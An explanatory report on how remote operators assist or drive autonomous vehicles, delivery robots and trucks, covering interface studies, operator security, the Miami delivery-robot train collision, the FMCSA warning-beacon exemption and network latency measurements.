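When a vehicle gets stuck, a human driver inside it has already been watching the street. A remote operator joins after the vehicle is stuck and has to build up the same understanding from a screen. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness. It consists of knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) argues that situation awareness differs significantly between ordinary driving and controlling a vehicle remotely. For example, a remote operator can't feel the road and may not hear it either.

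Adding more displays can give the operator too much information. One German prototype used six monitors and a touchscreen to show video, vehicle details, faults and a map. Thirteen people from public transport control centres tried it, and *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver* reports that their feedback was positive. Colley and colleagues point out that some of the suggested improvements concerned an overwhelming amount of information. They also describe a project in which 15 participants supervised ten automated trucks and helped in five events, but lacked information they needed to control the vehicle. The participants wanted a view of the full surroundings and were unsure when the automation could take over again.

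Wolf and Diermeyer tried to determine which information the operator's display should include. They collected 57 display elements from more than 60 existing interfaces. Four experts rated the elements for remote assistance and five rated them for remote driving, scoring each element as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2) at each stage of a session.

All four assistance experts considered the camera video, the vehicle's speed, the current mode of operation and a sign of who was in control to be necessary while the operator was helping. They rated the vehicle's predicted path almost as highly, with an average of 1.75. Latency and highlighted obstacles averaged 1.5, and oil level and oil temperature scored zero. The experts on remote driving also wanted the steering angle and the sounds inside and outside the car at that stage. With so few raters, one changed rating could move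 an average by a quarter of a point or more, so the broad pattern is more informative than the exact order.

The assistance experts rated the vehicle's confidence score at 0.75 on average and its explanation at 0.5, both below "nice to have". Wolf and Diermeyer asked only about information that stays on the screen permanently, so these ratings may not conflict with Colley and colleagues' interface, which displayed the reason for each request, as earlier research advised. An operator may want to read once that the van has stopped because every path crosses a solid line, and then have the message disappear.

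Wolf and Diermeyer then tested whether hiding information until it is needed would help. Thirty-six people guided a car about 50 metres through a residential street by clicking waypoints on a series of photographs. One version of the screen showed every element throughout, while the other showed fewer when the car was driving itself and added the rest when it needed help. Both displays changed from green to blue when the car needed input. The average time fell from 76.7 seconds with the full screen to 64.8 with the adaptive one, and the usability score rose from 68.5 to 76.6 out of 100.

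The gain in speed with the adaptive screen may be due more to practice than to design, because participants had already completed the same route with the full screen. The two screens were also identical while participants were guiding the car, which is when they did most of their clicking. Misclicks rose from 10 with the full screen to 14 with the adaptive one. The adaptive screen's higher usability score is better evidence in its favor, but the order of the tests could have affected that too.

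Colley and colleagues compared three ways of giving a car a path: drawing it with the mouse, placing separate waypoints, or choosing from up to three paths that the system suggested. The 23 participants, none with experience of remote operation, used the methods in varying order to guide simulated cars through motorway roadworks, with up to four cars needing help at once. They clearly preferred choosing a suggested path.

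| Way of giving a path | Workload (lower is better) | Usability out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a suggested path | 6.1 | 82 |
| Place waypoints | 8.0 | 65 |
| Draw the path | 9.7 | 58 |

Participants who chose suggested paths also kept the cars closer to the middle of the lane and made them wait less. Drawing left the most requests unresolved, especially with four cars at once.

Part of this advantage comes from the amount of road each input covered. At the initial zoom level, a participant needed at least three choices to get a car through the roadworks, compared with seven sets of waypoints or ten drawn paths. The experiment also left out network delay and assumed that the car could still generate usable paths but lacked the permission or the confidence to follow them. The van fits this assumption well, since its software can plot a way round the truck and rejects it only because of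 the solid line. But if a car has misread which lane the cones close, its suggestions might all be wrong, and an operator would need to draw a path or correct the car's picture of the road. Some participants asked for a way to switch between methods. Motional and Waymo already let their agents respond to a proposal or question from the car, or suggest a path themselves.

New operators can also overlook functions they already have. One participant wanted an option to reverse the car, and another wanted the view to jump to the end of the planned path. The system offered both, the first through the shift key and the second through a button.

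### Keeping other people out

An intruder who took over a remote operator's account could do whatever the operator can do, so the more control a company gives its operators, the more damage a break-in could cause. Aurora makes this argument for its trucks. Interiano writes that neither staff nor outsiders can drive them remotely, because the system has no such function. Tesla's operators can drive its cars directly, which would give an attacker more control, so the limits on speed and on when remote driving can start matter for security as well as for operators' mistakes.

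The companies describe similar defences. Operators at Waymo and Tesla must log in with a hardware-based second factor, such as a physical key, so a stolen password is not enough. The companies encrypt data between the vehicle and the control centre. May Mobility requires both ends of the connection to prove their identity with digital certificates, a method called mutual TLS. The van would therefore ignore an approval from an unknown computer, and the operator's computer would reject video from a fake van. Zoox also runs its traffic over a private wireless network that only authorised devices can join.

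Operators have limited access even after they log in. Waymo's software gives each account only the functions its holder has passed the certification test for, and agents have no access to the system that enforces this. Someone certified only to check cabins couldn't send a path, even by mistake. Tesla's operators cannot connect to a car at will, so they can't pick out a particular one, such as a car carrying someone they know.

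May Mobility's system also blocks expired commands. An operator might approve the van's path while the oncoming lane is clear, but if the mobile connection drops and the approval arrives 30 seconds late, a bus may be coming. The onboard check should detect the bus, but the van can discard an expired approval without relying on that check. An expiry time also helps against an attacker who records a genuine approval and resends it later.

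## Delivery robots, vans and trucks

A robotaxi passenger may be the first to notice that the car has stopped in the wrong place, and can call for help or tell an operator that a police officer is waving at the car. A vehicle that carries only goods has nobody on board to do this. On a restaurant delivery, staff see the vehicle at the start of the trip and the customer sees it at the end. In between, the company depends on the vehicle's sensors, remote operators and passers-by.

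Having no passenger also helps because nobody inside minds hard braking or a long wait, so the penalty for asking for help is smaller. In the earlier example of the asking rule, the break-even chance of a mistake was 1 in 500. If half of the penalty in that example came from a passenger's lost time, a van carrying only parcels should ask once the chance of a mistake reaches 1 in 1,000.

Speed and weight matter most when the vehicle has to stop. With gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared, a delivery robot at 11 mph stops in about 6 metres, while a truck at 65 mph takes about 210. At these speeds, an 80,000-pound truck has more than 12,000 times the kinetic energy of a robot that weighs 100 kg with its load. People can usually walk round a stopped robot, but a truck stopped on a freeway is in or beside traffic that may hit it at full speed, so it has to choose where to stop in advance.

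### Sidewalk robots

Sidewalk robots are small wheeled machines that carry meals and groceries along pavements. Starship, Serve Robotics, Coco and Kiwibot run them. Serve had more than 2,000 at the end of 2025 and received orders from Uber Eats and DoorDash, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US financial regulator.

Serve's robots start the day at a depot. Remote operators, whom the company calls supervisors, monitor the fleet by video over the mobile network. They help at intersections and when a robot gets stuck, for example because scaffolding or a queue outside a shop is blocking the pavement. If a robot is damaged, or its battery is too low for the return trip, Serve sends a nearby employee to repair it or bring it back.

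Reaching an intersection can be enough to trigger a request for human help, even when the robot's software has no doubt about what to do. A mistake on the pavement usually causes a bump or a delay, but a mistake on the crossing may put the robot in front of a car whose driver can't see a machine lower than the bonnet. Serve argues that robots which can call on people occasionally are quicker and cheaper to develop than fully autonomous ones, "especially when it comes to high consequence safety-critical decisions".

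Robotaxi companies describe the human's role very differently. Waymo told the Senate inquiry that its help requests aren't designed to assist with real-time collision avoidance. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a crossing is divided into two decisions, whether to set off and how to react to traffic on the way across. A robot at the kerb can safely wait ten seconds for a person to make the first decision, but that is far too long once it is halfway across and a car turns towards it. Serve leaves the second decision to the robot, whose emergency braking overrides any operator command that would put it at risk of a collision.

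The override suggests that Serve's operators can order a robot to move, not just approve its plans. But emergency braking responds to objects, so it won't prevent mistakes that don't involve hitting anything. For example, police tape across a pavement may hang high enough for a robot to pass underneath, with clear ground beyond it. An operator who mistook the tape for building-site litter could send the robot into an emergency scene without triggering the brakes.

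A stationary robot can also do harm. A robot waiting for permission to cross will naturally stop at the dropped kerb, which is also where a wheelchair user leaves the road. Someone on foot can step round the robot, but a wheelchair user coming the other way may have to stay in the traffic lane until it moves. Because the robot has hit nobody, its software may not register a problem. Developers can avoid this by programming the robot to move a metre to one side before it asks for help. Serve lists accessibility complaints and breaches of disability access laws among its business risks.

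How much a person does for each robot varies between companies and has changed over time. In January 2022, Serve announced robots capable of Level 4 autonomy. On SAE International's scale, this means that the system can do all the driving within its operational design domain, and reach a safe stop there, without a human to fall back on. Serve says its competitors use remotely operated robots, and argues that its own cost less to run because one operator can oversee several deliveries at once.

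Serve doesn't specify how many robots "several" means in its description of its business. The company had 380 employees at the end of 2025, with 49% in operations, or about 11 robots for each operations employee. This ratio differs from the number of robots per remote operator because operations staff may also repair, charge and collect robots, they don't all work at the same time, and some robots are likely to be idle at any moment.

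It is also hard to tell how often the robots need help. NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI*, a page by Serve's chip supplier, says the robots have made over 100,000 deliveries, with a completion rate of 99.8%. But a delivery would count as complete even if the robot needed an operator at every crossing, so the rate doesn't measure autonomy.

Faster robots leave the operator less time to intervene. Serve's third-generation robot can reach 11 mph, more than three times walking pace. At that speed it covers about 25 metres in five seconds, and someone watching several video feeds could easily take that long to notice a problem on one of them. Serve believes that robots that rely mainly on human oversight can't reach the highest levels of safety, because people make mistakes. This view is consistent with using people at crossings, as long as the robot can avoid a collision without them.

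### The Miami railway crossing

On the evening of 15 January 2026, a Coco robot making an Uber Eats delivery stopped on a railway line in Miami. It stood there for about 15 minutes before a Brightline passenger train destroyed it, according to Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision (NDTV, *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami*). Nobody was reported hurt. Coco blamed a rare hardware failure.

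People watch over Coco's robots. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public register of incidents, calls these people "human safety pilots". The summary doesn't specify whether a pilot or the software was steering when the robot reached the tracks. If Coco's explanation is right, this may not have mattered much, because neither could have moved the robot after a fault disabled its motors.

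Landymore's *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive* presents the collision as another example of self-driving machines struggling in cities. That description fits if the robot misjudged the crossing or failed to recognize the train's horn, but a broken motor would have stranded a cart under full remote control in the same spot. The broken motor explanation comes from Coco, however, and the company has an interest in a cause that doesn't involve its software.

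Fifteen minutes is plenty of time for an operator to learn that a robot is in trouble. Fox Business' *SEE IT* (2026) reports that, according to Dapelo, an Uber Eats driver told Coco where the robot was, and the train came within minutes. His account doesn't show whether Coco's staff already knew. Either way, advice was useless by then, because someone had to lift the robot off the rails or get the railway to stop the train.

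A remote operator could at least telephone the railway. Level crossings in the United States have a blue sign with the railway's emergency number, and a company could store the number for every crossing on its robots' routes so that an operator could call within seconds of an alarm. The company could also keep its robots away from railways altogether, but trips would be longer and it couldn't serve some customers.

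A robot that develops a fault should usually stop, but stopping on a railway line is dangerous. Serve's robots have a mechanical brake that stops them if the power, electronics or computer fails. The brake keeps a disabled robot from rolling off a sloping pavement into the road, but on a railway line it would hold the robot in the path of a train. A robot therefore has to test its motors and battery, and check that there is room on the far side, before it enters a crossing. These checks would not catch a part that fails without warning while the robot is on the rails.

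There may have been a second collision. Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) reports that a train destroyed a food delivery robot in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday, and that bystanders couldn't intervene. But this account is so similar to the Miami collision, which happened on a Thursday, that it may describe the same robot with the wrong place and day.

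Patronis (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked the National Transportation Safety Board for information about the Miami collision. He noted that the robot was small compared with the train and said he could imagine a far more severe case. A loaded truck whose motor failed on the same crossing could derail a train.

### Road delivery vans

Delivery vans use the road, so a driverless van stuck behind a double-parked truck can't wait on the pavement as a delivery robot can. The van can also cause this kind of obstruction itself. If there is no free space outside a customer's house, a human courier might double-park for a minute and run to the door. A driverless van has to wait for the customer to come out, and other vehicles may have to cross the centre line to get past.

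Nuro, a Californian company founded in 2016, was an early developer of such vans. In 2020 it received the first permit to deploy driverless vehicles in California. In its reply to the Senate, Nuro says its remote operators give "limited, structured input" and do not directly drive the vehicles. The ADS can override input that would create a safety risk. If the vehicle loses its connection completely, it brings itself to a safe state.

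Nuro reports more than 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads "with no at-fault incidents". Waymo's cars cover that distance in about three days, so the record is fairly short. The claim also covers only at-fault incidents. If a Nuro van stopped in its lane for five minutes and another driver ran into it, the company might well not count the crash as its own fault, although a quicker answer from a remote operator could have prevented it.

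The figures in Nuro's letter cover all of its operations together, and the company now offers its driving system for ride services and privately owned cars as well as deliveries. The rate of help requests from delivery vans could be higher or lower than the fleet average.

A stuck delivery van can be harder to recover than a stuck robotaxi. If the robotaxi is based on an ordinary car, an employee can get in and drive it away. Some delivery vans have no driver's seat or steering wheel, so the crew needs a separate controller or a tow truck, and a police officer can't clear the lane alone. Neolix and Zelos run large fleets of delivery vans in China. In fleets of that size, stuck vans are a problem for the city as well as the company, because a van that waits an hour for a tow truck can hold up traffic even if most of its parcels aren't urgent.

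### Aurora's trucks

Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston on 27 April 2025, some with a person in the back seat and some with nobody on board. Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* (2025) reports that Aurora announced on 16 May that it was putting a person back in the front seat at the request of Paccar, the truck manufacturer. Aurora later extended its routes to Fort Worth, El Paso and Phoenix.

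A truck requests help when human context would be useful. Interiano gives the example of an unusual road closure. The remote operator can advise but not drive, and Interiano compares this role to that of a dispatcher who advises a human truck driver. Under Aurora's safety requirements, a truck should be just as safe if nobody answers its request, for whatever reason. In that case, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

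This requirement is nearly unavoidable at freeway speed. A truck at 65 mph reaches a closure 300 metres ahead in about ten seconds, so it has to begin slowing or changing lanes before an operator is likely to answer. Once the truck is out of immediate danger, the operator can advise it on how to get past the closure and continue to its destination.

The fallback still depends on the truck detecting that it has a problem. If an Aurora truck failed to recognise a construction zone, as some of Waymo's cars did, it might not send a request, and without an unanswered request the fallback would not start.

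"Pulling safely off the freeway" can mean taking an exit or stopping on the shoulder. A truck that takes an exit can stop on a quiet street or at a truck stop, while one on the shoulder may stand a metre or two from the traffic. A truck that only lacks an answer from a remote helper can usually drive on to the next exit, but one with a failing brake or a burst tyre may get no further than the shoulder, and a sudden loss of power could leave it in its lane.

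Aurora rules out remote driving, so nobody in its control rooms can drive a stranded truck out of a bad position, as Tesla's operators can with a car. The truck has to wait for a crew. Ruling out remote driving also protects against intruders, which matters more for a loaded truck than for a car because a hijacked truck could kill many people.

The operators work in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh. They work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days in a row. They must have a driving licence, a clean record and at least five years' driving history. Some used to drive Aurora's trucks and hold commercial licences, so they know first-hand how much road a loaded trailer needs.

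Interiano gave few figures. When the senator asked how often vehicles request help, Interiano said the frequency varies. Interiano didn't give the delay before an operator responds, on the grounds that the truck operates safely without one. Asked about crashes or near-misses in which remote assistance had played a part, Interiano repeated that operators only advise. Aurora's reply doesn't settle the matter, because bad advice can contribute to a crash even if the software does the steering. Motional answered the same question by saying it had had no such incidents.

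An outside review offers some support for Aurora's approach. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports that Edge Case, an engineering firm, spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case, the argument and evidence that its trucks are safe enough for public roads. Edge Case examined the overall structure and a sample of the evidence, and called the case "well-structured". Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board, although Aurora says he had no part in choosing the project or influencing its findings. A review of this kind can establish that the argument about unanswered requests is coherent, but measuring how often trucks reach an exit or end up on the shoulder requires operating data.

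Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and 30,000 by 2030, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026). Its rival Kodiak plans to carry goods for IKEA without a human on board, after delivering more than 1,300 loads with an observer.

### Warning beacons in place of triangles

US regulations require the driver of a truck stopped on the shoulder to switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, put out three reflective triangles, or flares, to warn the traffic behind. Neither a driverless truck nor a remote operator can put these out. Without a change in the rule, a company would have needed people within ten minutes' drive of every point on its routes. At 60 mph, a crew can cover ten miles of road in either direction, so the roughly 240 miles between Dallas and Houston would have needed about 12 crews on duty day and night.

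Aurora and Waymo asked in 2023 to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates commercial trucks, refused in December 2024. According to FMCSA (2024), the request covered any company in a similar position and even "variants" of the lights, and it did not provide for adequate monitoring. Aurora sued, then dropped the case after receiving a temporary waiver in October 2025. The agency has issued further waivers, including one in a letter of 8 April 2026 (FMCSA, 2026).

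On 7 October 2026, FMCSA granted a five-year exemption that lets driverless trucks use flashing amber beacons instead of warning triangles. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) lists the main conditions. The exemption covers trucks with Level 4 systems, and other companies can use it once they have notified the agency. The beacons must be visible from the front and rear and start flashing within five minutes of the stop, and the hazard lights must also be on. Companies must report within five days any crash that happens while a truck is required to use its beacons, and must submit a report on their operations every year.

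| | Triangles | Cab-mounted beacons |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Position | On the road, behind and in front of the truck | High on the cab |
| Near a bend or hilltop | One goes 100 to 500 feet from the truck, towards the bend or hilltop | Same position as always |
| Ways to fail | Wind or traffic knocks them over, or the driver misplaces them or is too badly hurt to set them out | The truck is on its side, or the lights fail |
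| Person at risk | The driver, on foot beside the traffic | Nobody |

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents independent truckers, opposed the exemption. It argued that the research Aurora relied on didn't cover the range of bends, hills, weather and emergencies that trucks meet. Michael Eaton, who commented on the application, wrote that the "advance warning distance" triangles give matters, not just their visibility, as Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) reports.

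How much this distance helps depends on the road. At 65 mph, a driver covers 100 feet in about one second. On a divided highway, where the regulations put the furthest triangle 200 feet behind the truck, the driver passes it about two seconds before reaching the truck. On a long straight, a flashing light high on the cab could easily attract attention sooner than a triangle on the ground. But if the truck is just beyond a bend, drivers can't see the light until they can see the truck. A triangle 500 feet back would give them about five seconds' notice. OOIDA's objection is therefore strongest for bends and hilltops. Aurora could reduce the problem by having its trucks stop on straight stretches, but this wouldn't work for a truck that has lost power.

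Beacons can also fail when a truck loses power. An electrical fault could stop a truck and put out its beacons at the same time, whereas a triangle works whatever has happened to the truck. The FMCSA accepts that beacons may fail in unusual cases, such as when a truck is on its side, but replies that triangles fail too and that it has no data suggesting beacons would fail more often, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). Little data was available. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), citing the company's application, records that 34 Aurora trucks drove more than 500,000 miles with beacons between October 2025 and January 2026. The beacons flashed for a total of nearly ten hours, with no faults and no collisions.

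Ten hours of flashing is too little to show much about safety. Even if stopped trucks were hit at the catastrophic rate of once every 3.3 hours of flashing, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no collision in ten hours. The mileage doesn't help, because the beacons are off while a truck is driving. With 30,000 trucks that stopped as often, Aurora would accumulate about 8,800 hours of flashing every three months. The crash reports that the exemption requires would then become informative, but the trucks would already be on the road.

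To set out warning triangles, a driver has to walk along the shoulder beside fast traffic. Beacons remove that danger, which is one reason the Truckload Carriers Association welcomed the decision. The agency has suggested it may consider beacons for trucks with human drivers as well.

Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight by cargo van in areas of Texas and Oklahoma where Aurora operates, asked a federal appeals court in September to halt the waivers. He argued that disabled trucks without warning triangles put him at particular risk because his vehicle is much lighter. The FMCSA called this speculative, since he would have to come across a disabled truck and then crash because it had beacons instead of triangles. The court refused on 5 October to suspend the waiver while it considered the case, Land Line reports. The same day, Giannoulias asked it to reconsider and submitted what he said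 were internal documents from an Aurora employee about the company's operations and safety. Two days later, Aurora asked the court to seal them.

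## Delay and dropouts in the connection

Delivery robots, robotaxis and trucks all rely on mobile networks to reach their operators, so operators always see the street with a delay. The delay is usually a fraction of a second, but it can reach several seconds when the signal is weak or the vehicle passes from one mast to the next. A short delay mainly matters to an operator who is steering, but a long one can also mislead an operator who only gives advice.

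### Where the time goes

Suppose an operator is driving the delivery van remotely and a child runs into the street. A camera captures the child, and a computer in the van compresses (encodes) the image. The mobile network carries the image to the control centre (the uplink), where another computer decodes it and a screen displays it. The operator sees the child and turns the steering wheel. Software converts that movement into a command, the network carries the command to the van (the downlink), and a motor turns the van's front wheels.

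Researchers split this chain into two parts at the operator. Glass-to-glass latency is the time from when something happens in front of the camera to when it appears on the operator's screen. Motion-to-motion latency is the time from when the operator moves a control to when the vehicle makes the matching movement. Neither includes the operator's reaction time.

In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured video and steering delay on a research car in Luxembourg. They put a small light in front of the camera and a light sensor on the operator's screen, and timed how long the light took to appear on the screen. They also fixed gyroscopes to the operator's and the car's steering wheels, and timed the gap between the first wheel starting to turn and the second. GPS signals synchronised the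 clocks at both ends, and the equipment added an error of about 4 ms. The car stood in a car park, and the researchers took more than 100 measurements each on commercial 4G and 5G networks.

| Stage | Average delay on 5G |
|---|---|
| Camera | 120 ms (estimated) |
| Image processing in the car | 39 ms |
| Uplink | 15 ms |
| Image processing at the control centre | 11 ms |
| Screen | 8 ms |
| Glass-to-glass total | 193 ms |
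| Operator's reaction | Not included |
| Operator's steering wheel | 5 ms |
| Command processing at both ends | 20 ms |
| Downlink | 10 ms |
| Steering motor and its controller | 270 ms (estimated) |
| Motion-to-motion total | 306 ms |

The researchers could not time the camera or the steering motor directly, so they estimated the combined delay of the two by subtracting the other stages from each total. Together they account for about 390 of the 499 ms. The network accounts for 25 ms, or 5%, and 5G was barely faster than 4G, with a median total of 498 ms against 516 ms. A faster camera or steering motor would therefore have helped this car much more than a better network.

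The measured delay also depends on how researchers measure it. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) reported median steering delays above 750 ms, more than twice the 2026 figure. Its sensors reacted only when a magnet on the wheel passed them, so any hesitation in the wheel's movement counted as delay. The same tests showed that the steering responded about 163 ms faster at 10 km/h than when the car was parked, because stationary tyres resist turning. The 2026 figures may therefore be somewhat high for a moving car. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), an earlier trial by the same group, also traced most of the delay to the steering.

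The total delay was much lower in a Hungarian trial. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (Krecht, Budai and colleagues, 2023) describes an operator who drove a car from about 150 km away over a private 5G network. The network round trip averaged about 30 ms, and delays from software and actuators brought the total to about 120 ms. Since the two networks were about equally fast, the gap of nearly 400 ms between the Hungarian and Luxembourg totals must come from the equipment or from what each team counted. The Hungarian team doesn't say whether its total includes the camera and the screen. It considers the delay satisfactory for city speeds, but gives no measurements of how accurately the operator drove.

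### Delay as distance

A vehicle keeps moving while the picture and the command are on their way. The distance it covers is

distance = speed × delay

A van at 30 mph travels 13.4 metres each second, so in 300 ms it covers 4.0 metres. The table adds an assumed reaction time of one second, then shows a four-second delay, which is about how long the video can lag when a mobile network is performing badly.

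| Speed | 300 ms | 300 ms plus 1 s to react | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 1.2 m | 3.6 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 5.8 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 17 m | 54 m |
| 65 mph | 8.7 m | 38 m | 116 m |

These are the distances the vehicle travels before it begins to slow down. A driver on board also needs time to react, so in normal conditions remote driving adds only the distance in the 300 ms column. At 10 mph, an operator can allow for this added distance by keeping an extra metre or two from everything. At 65 mph, the added distance is nearly two car lengths, and the braking distance is about 42 times as long as at 10 mph because it grows with the square of the speed.

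Delay is a major reason to cap a car's speed during remote driving. Tesla's operators can drive at up to 10 mph, and Waymo's tool for clearing a freeway lane moves the car at 2 mph. During a four-second delay, a car at 2 mph moves about the width of a freeway lane, but a car at 10 mph moves 18 metres, far enough to cross a junction. Tesla's cap therefore isn't enough unless its connection check also keeps running during the drive and stops the car if the link deteriorates.

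### How delay upsets steering

Delay also makes it hard to keep a vehicle in its lane. If the vehicle drifts left, the operator steers right, but the video doesn't show the correction at once, so the operator may steer further. By the time the screen shows the vehicle in the middle of the lane, it has already moved too far right. The operator then steers left, again too late and too far. With a short delay these swings shrink, but with a longer one each can be larger than the last.

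Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, studied this effect in a simulator. An automatic controller, rather than a human, followed the lane using delayed video from one forward camera, with a target speed of 30 km/h. The six courses were three routes with bends and the section of each route that required the most steering. The researchers ran each course five times at each of six delay settings, for a total of 180 runs, or 30 per setting.

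| Delay added to video | Measured video delay, one way | Delay added to commands | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 62 ms | 0 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | 136 ms | 0 ms | 93% |
| 150 ms | 211 ms | 0 ms | 50% |
| 225 ms | 287 ms | 0 ms | 37% |
| 150 ms | 211 ms | 75 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 287 ms | 100 ms | 10% |

Khalil and Kwon conclude that stability collapses between 150 and 225 ms of added delay. But the steepest fall came earlier. Completed runs dropped from 28 to 15 as the added delay rose from 75 to 150 ms, and only from 15 to 11 as it rose to 225 ms. The collapse therefore began at a total measured delay between 136 and 211 ms.

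Delay in the commands did about as much harm as delay in the video. With 150 ms added to the video and 75 ms to the commands, the car completed 9 runs, compared with 11 when all 225 ms was added to the video. This is as expected if stability depends on the total delay around the control loop. A company that publishes only its video delay therefore leaves out the command delay, which also affects remote driving.

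The experiment is stronger evidence that steering can fail suddenly than of how much delay a human could handle. Even without added delay, the controller's 95th-percentile error was about 2.3 metres, which left little margin for more. A person can compensate for delay by slowing down before a bend or waiting to see the effect of a small correction. However, the simulated delay was constant and the road had no other traffic, which made the task easier than driving on a real street.

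In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants steered a mobile robot, not a full-size car, at six levels of delay. Their speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. The reported statistics correspond to only ten participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect at shorter delays.

In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, which suggests that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. Engineers still quote older limits that come from different tasks. Provost and colleagues trace a recommended maximum of 170 ms to a 2007 review of remotely operated robots. They trace another claim, that performance starts to suffer at 100 ms and becomes unacceptable at 500 ms, to a 2002 study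 of multiplayer computer games.

The later experiments don't support treating 300 ms as a boundary between safe and dangerous. Khalil and Kwon's controller failed half its runs at a video delay of 211 ms, while the Luxembourg car had a total delay of about 500 ms, not counting human reaction time. A safe limit depends on the speed, the road and which parts of the chain the figure includes. A delay of 500 ms may be tolerable at walking pace on an empty street, but even 200 ms may be too long on a bend at 30 km/h.

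### What the companies report

The Senate inquiry asked seven companies for their average and worst-case latency. The table combines the figures in their letters with those that some companies later gave the senator's staff.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Median one-way: 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres abroad | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, vehicle to operator | 500 ms |
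| Nuro | 200 ms one-way | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms vehicle to operator, 80 ms operator to vehicle | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies because they may not measure the same delay. Waymo's letter defines latency as the time to transmit information between agent and car, excluding the time to assign and answer the request. But 150 ms is ten times the uplink delay in Luxembourg, so Waymo may be including some video processing. Nuro's letter gives a "total delay" of a few hundred milliseconds without specifying when it starts and ends.

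Motional's delays differ by direction because video contains more data and takes longer to process and send than a short instruction. Judged by the downlink figure alone, its connection would look like the fastest of all. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on its test platform, with about 300 ms from vehicle to operator and 100 ms back.

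The latency gap between Waymo's centres is part of a dispute over its use of agents in the Philippines. Waymo argues that distance matters much less than the route data takes through the network, and points out that its two US centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Senator Markey's office replies that Waymo's own figures show a much longer delay abroad. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so 1,000 miles adds only about 8 ms, which is easy to miss in a median of 150 ms. A 12,000 km cable across the Pacific adds at least 60 ms. Distance therefore probably explains more than half of the 100 ms gap, and the senator's office is right that overseas work adds latency, though how much this matters depends on what the agents do.

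The most important information missing from the table is Tesla's, because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose operators can take direct control. Aurora's missing information matters less because its trucks don't depend on a response from a remote operator.

May Mobility's worst-case delay of 500 ms could be the longest the company has measured on a working connection, or the limit beyond which its software treats the connection as broken. The senator's office doesn't report which, or how often delays come close to 500 ms. The figure can't be the longest delay possible, because a mobile connection can fail altogether.

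### Why advice tolerates more delay

Every correction has to travel through the network when an operator drives the van. If the operator gives advice instead, the ADS makes the corrections on board, using sensor data only a fraction of a second old.

Latency is also a small part of the few seconds that Waymo's cars typically wait for advice. If an agent in the Philippines takes five seconds to respond, the extra 100 ms in each direction adds 4%. The difference between a quick agent and a slow one is likely to be larger. Waymo says it doesn't use remote driving because that is more sensitive to latency than remote advice.

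Zoox goes further in its letter, saying its robotaxi would not act on guidance based on an outdated picture if the guidance "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This is plausible when the sensors can detect the conflict, as Waymo's did with the cyclist in its video.

The protection is weaker when the operator supplies a fact that the vehicle can't check. Suppose the operator has to judge whether anyone is in the truck's cab. Video that is four seconds old shows an empty seat, so the operator tells the van to pass, but the driver has since climbed back in. The van moves into the oncoming lane just as the truck pulls away. The van's sensors will detect the truck's movement, but by then the van is on the wrong side of the road with nowhere to pull in. Delay can also mislead the operator about a police officer's gestures, because an officer who was waving traffic on may since have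 raised a hand to stop it.

A frozen picture is especially hard to recognise on a quiet street, because a live view of parked cars looks the same. The control software can compare each image's capture time with the current time and warn the operator if the difference is too large.

According to Senator Markey's office, no research or federal standard has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. The office asks whether outdated video contributed to a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Austin, but it offers no evidence that the video was late.

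### Narrow uplinks

Mobile networks are built mainly for people who download more than they upload, but a vehicle that needs help uploads more than it downloads. *Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2023) starts from targets set by 5GAA, an association of car and telecoms companies. For remote driving, each vehicle sends video from four cameras at 8 megabits per second (Mbps) each (32 Mbps in all), and 99% of the data has to arrive within 100 ms. The operator's commands need only 0.4 Mbps, but 99.999% of them have to arrive within 20 ms.

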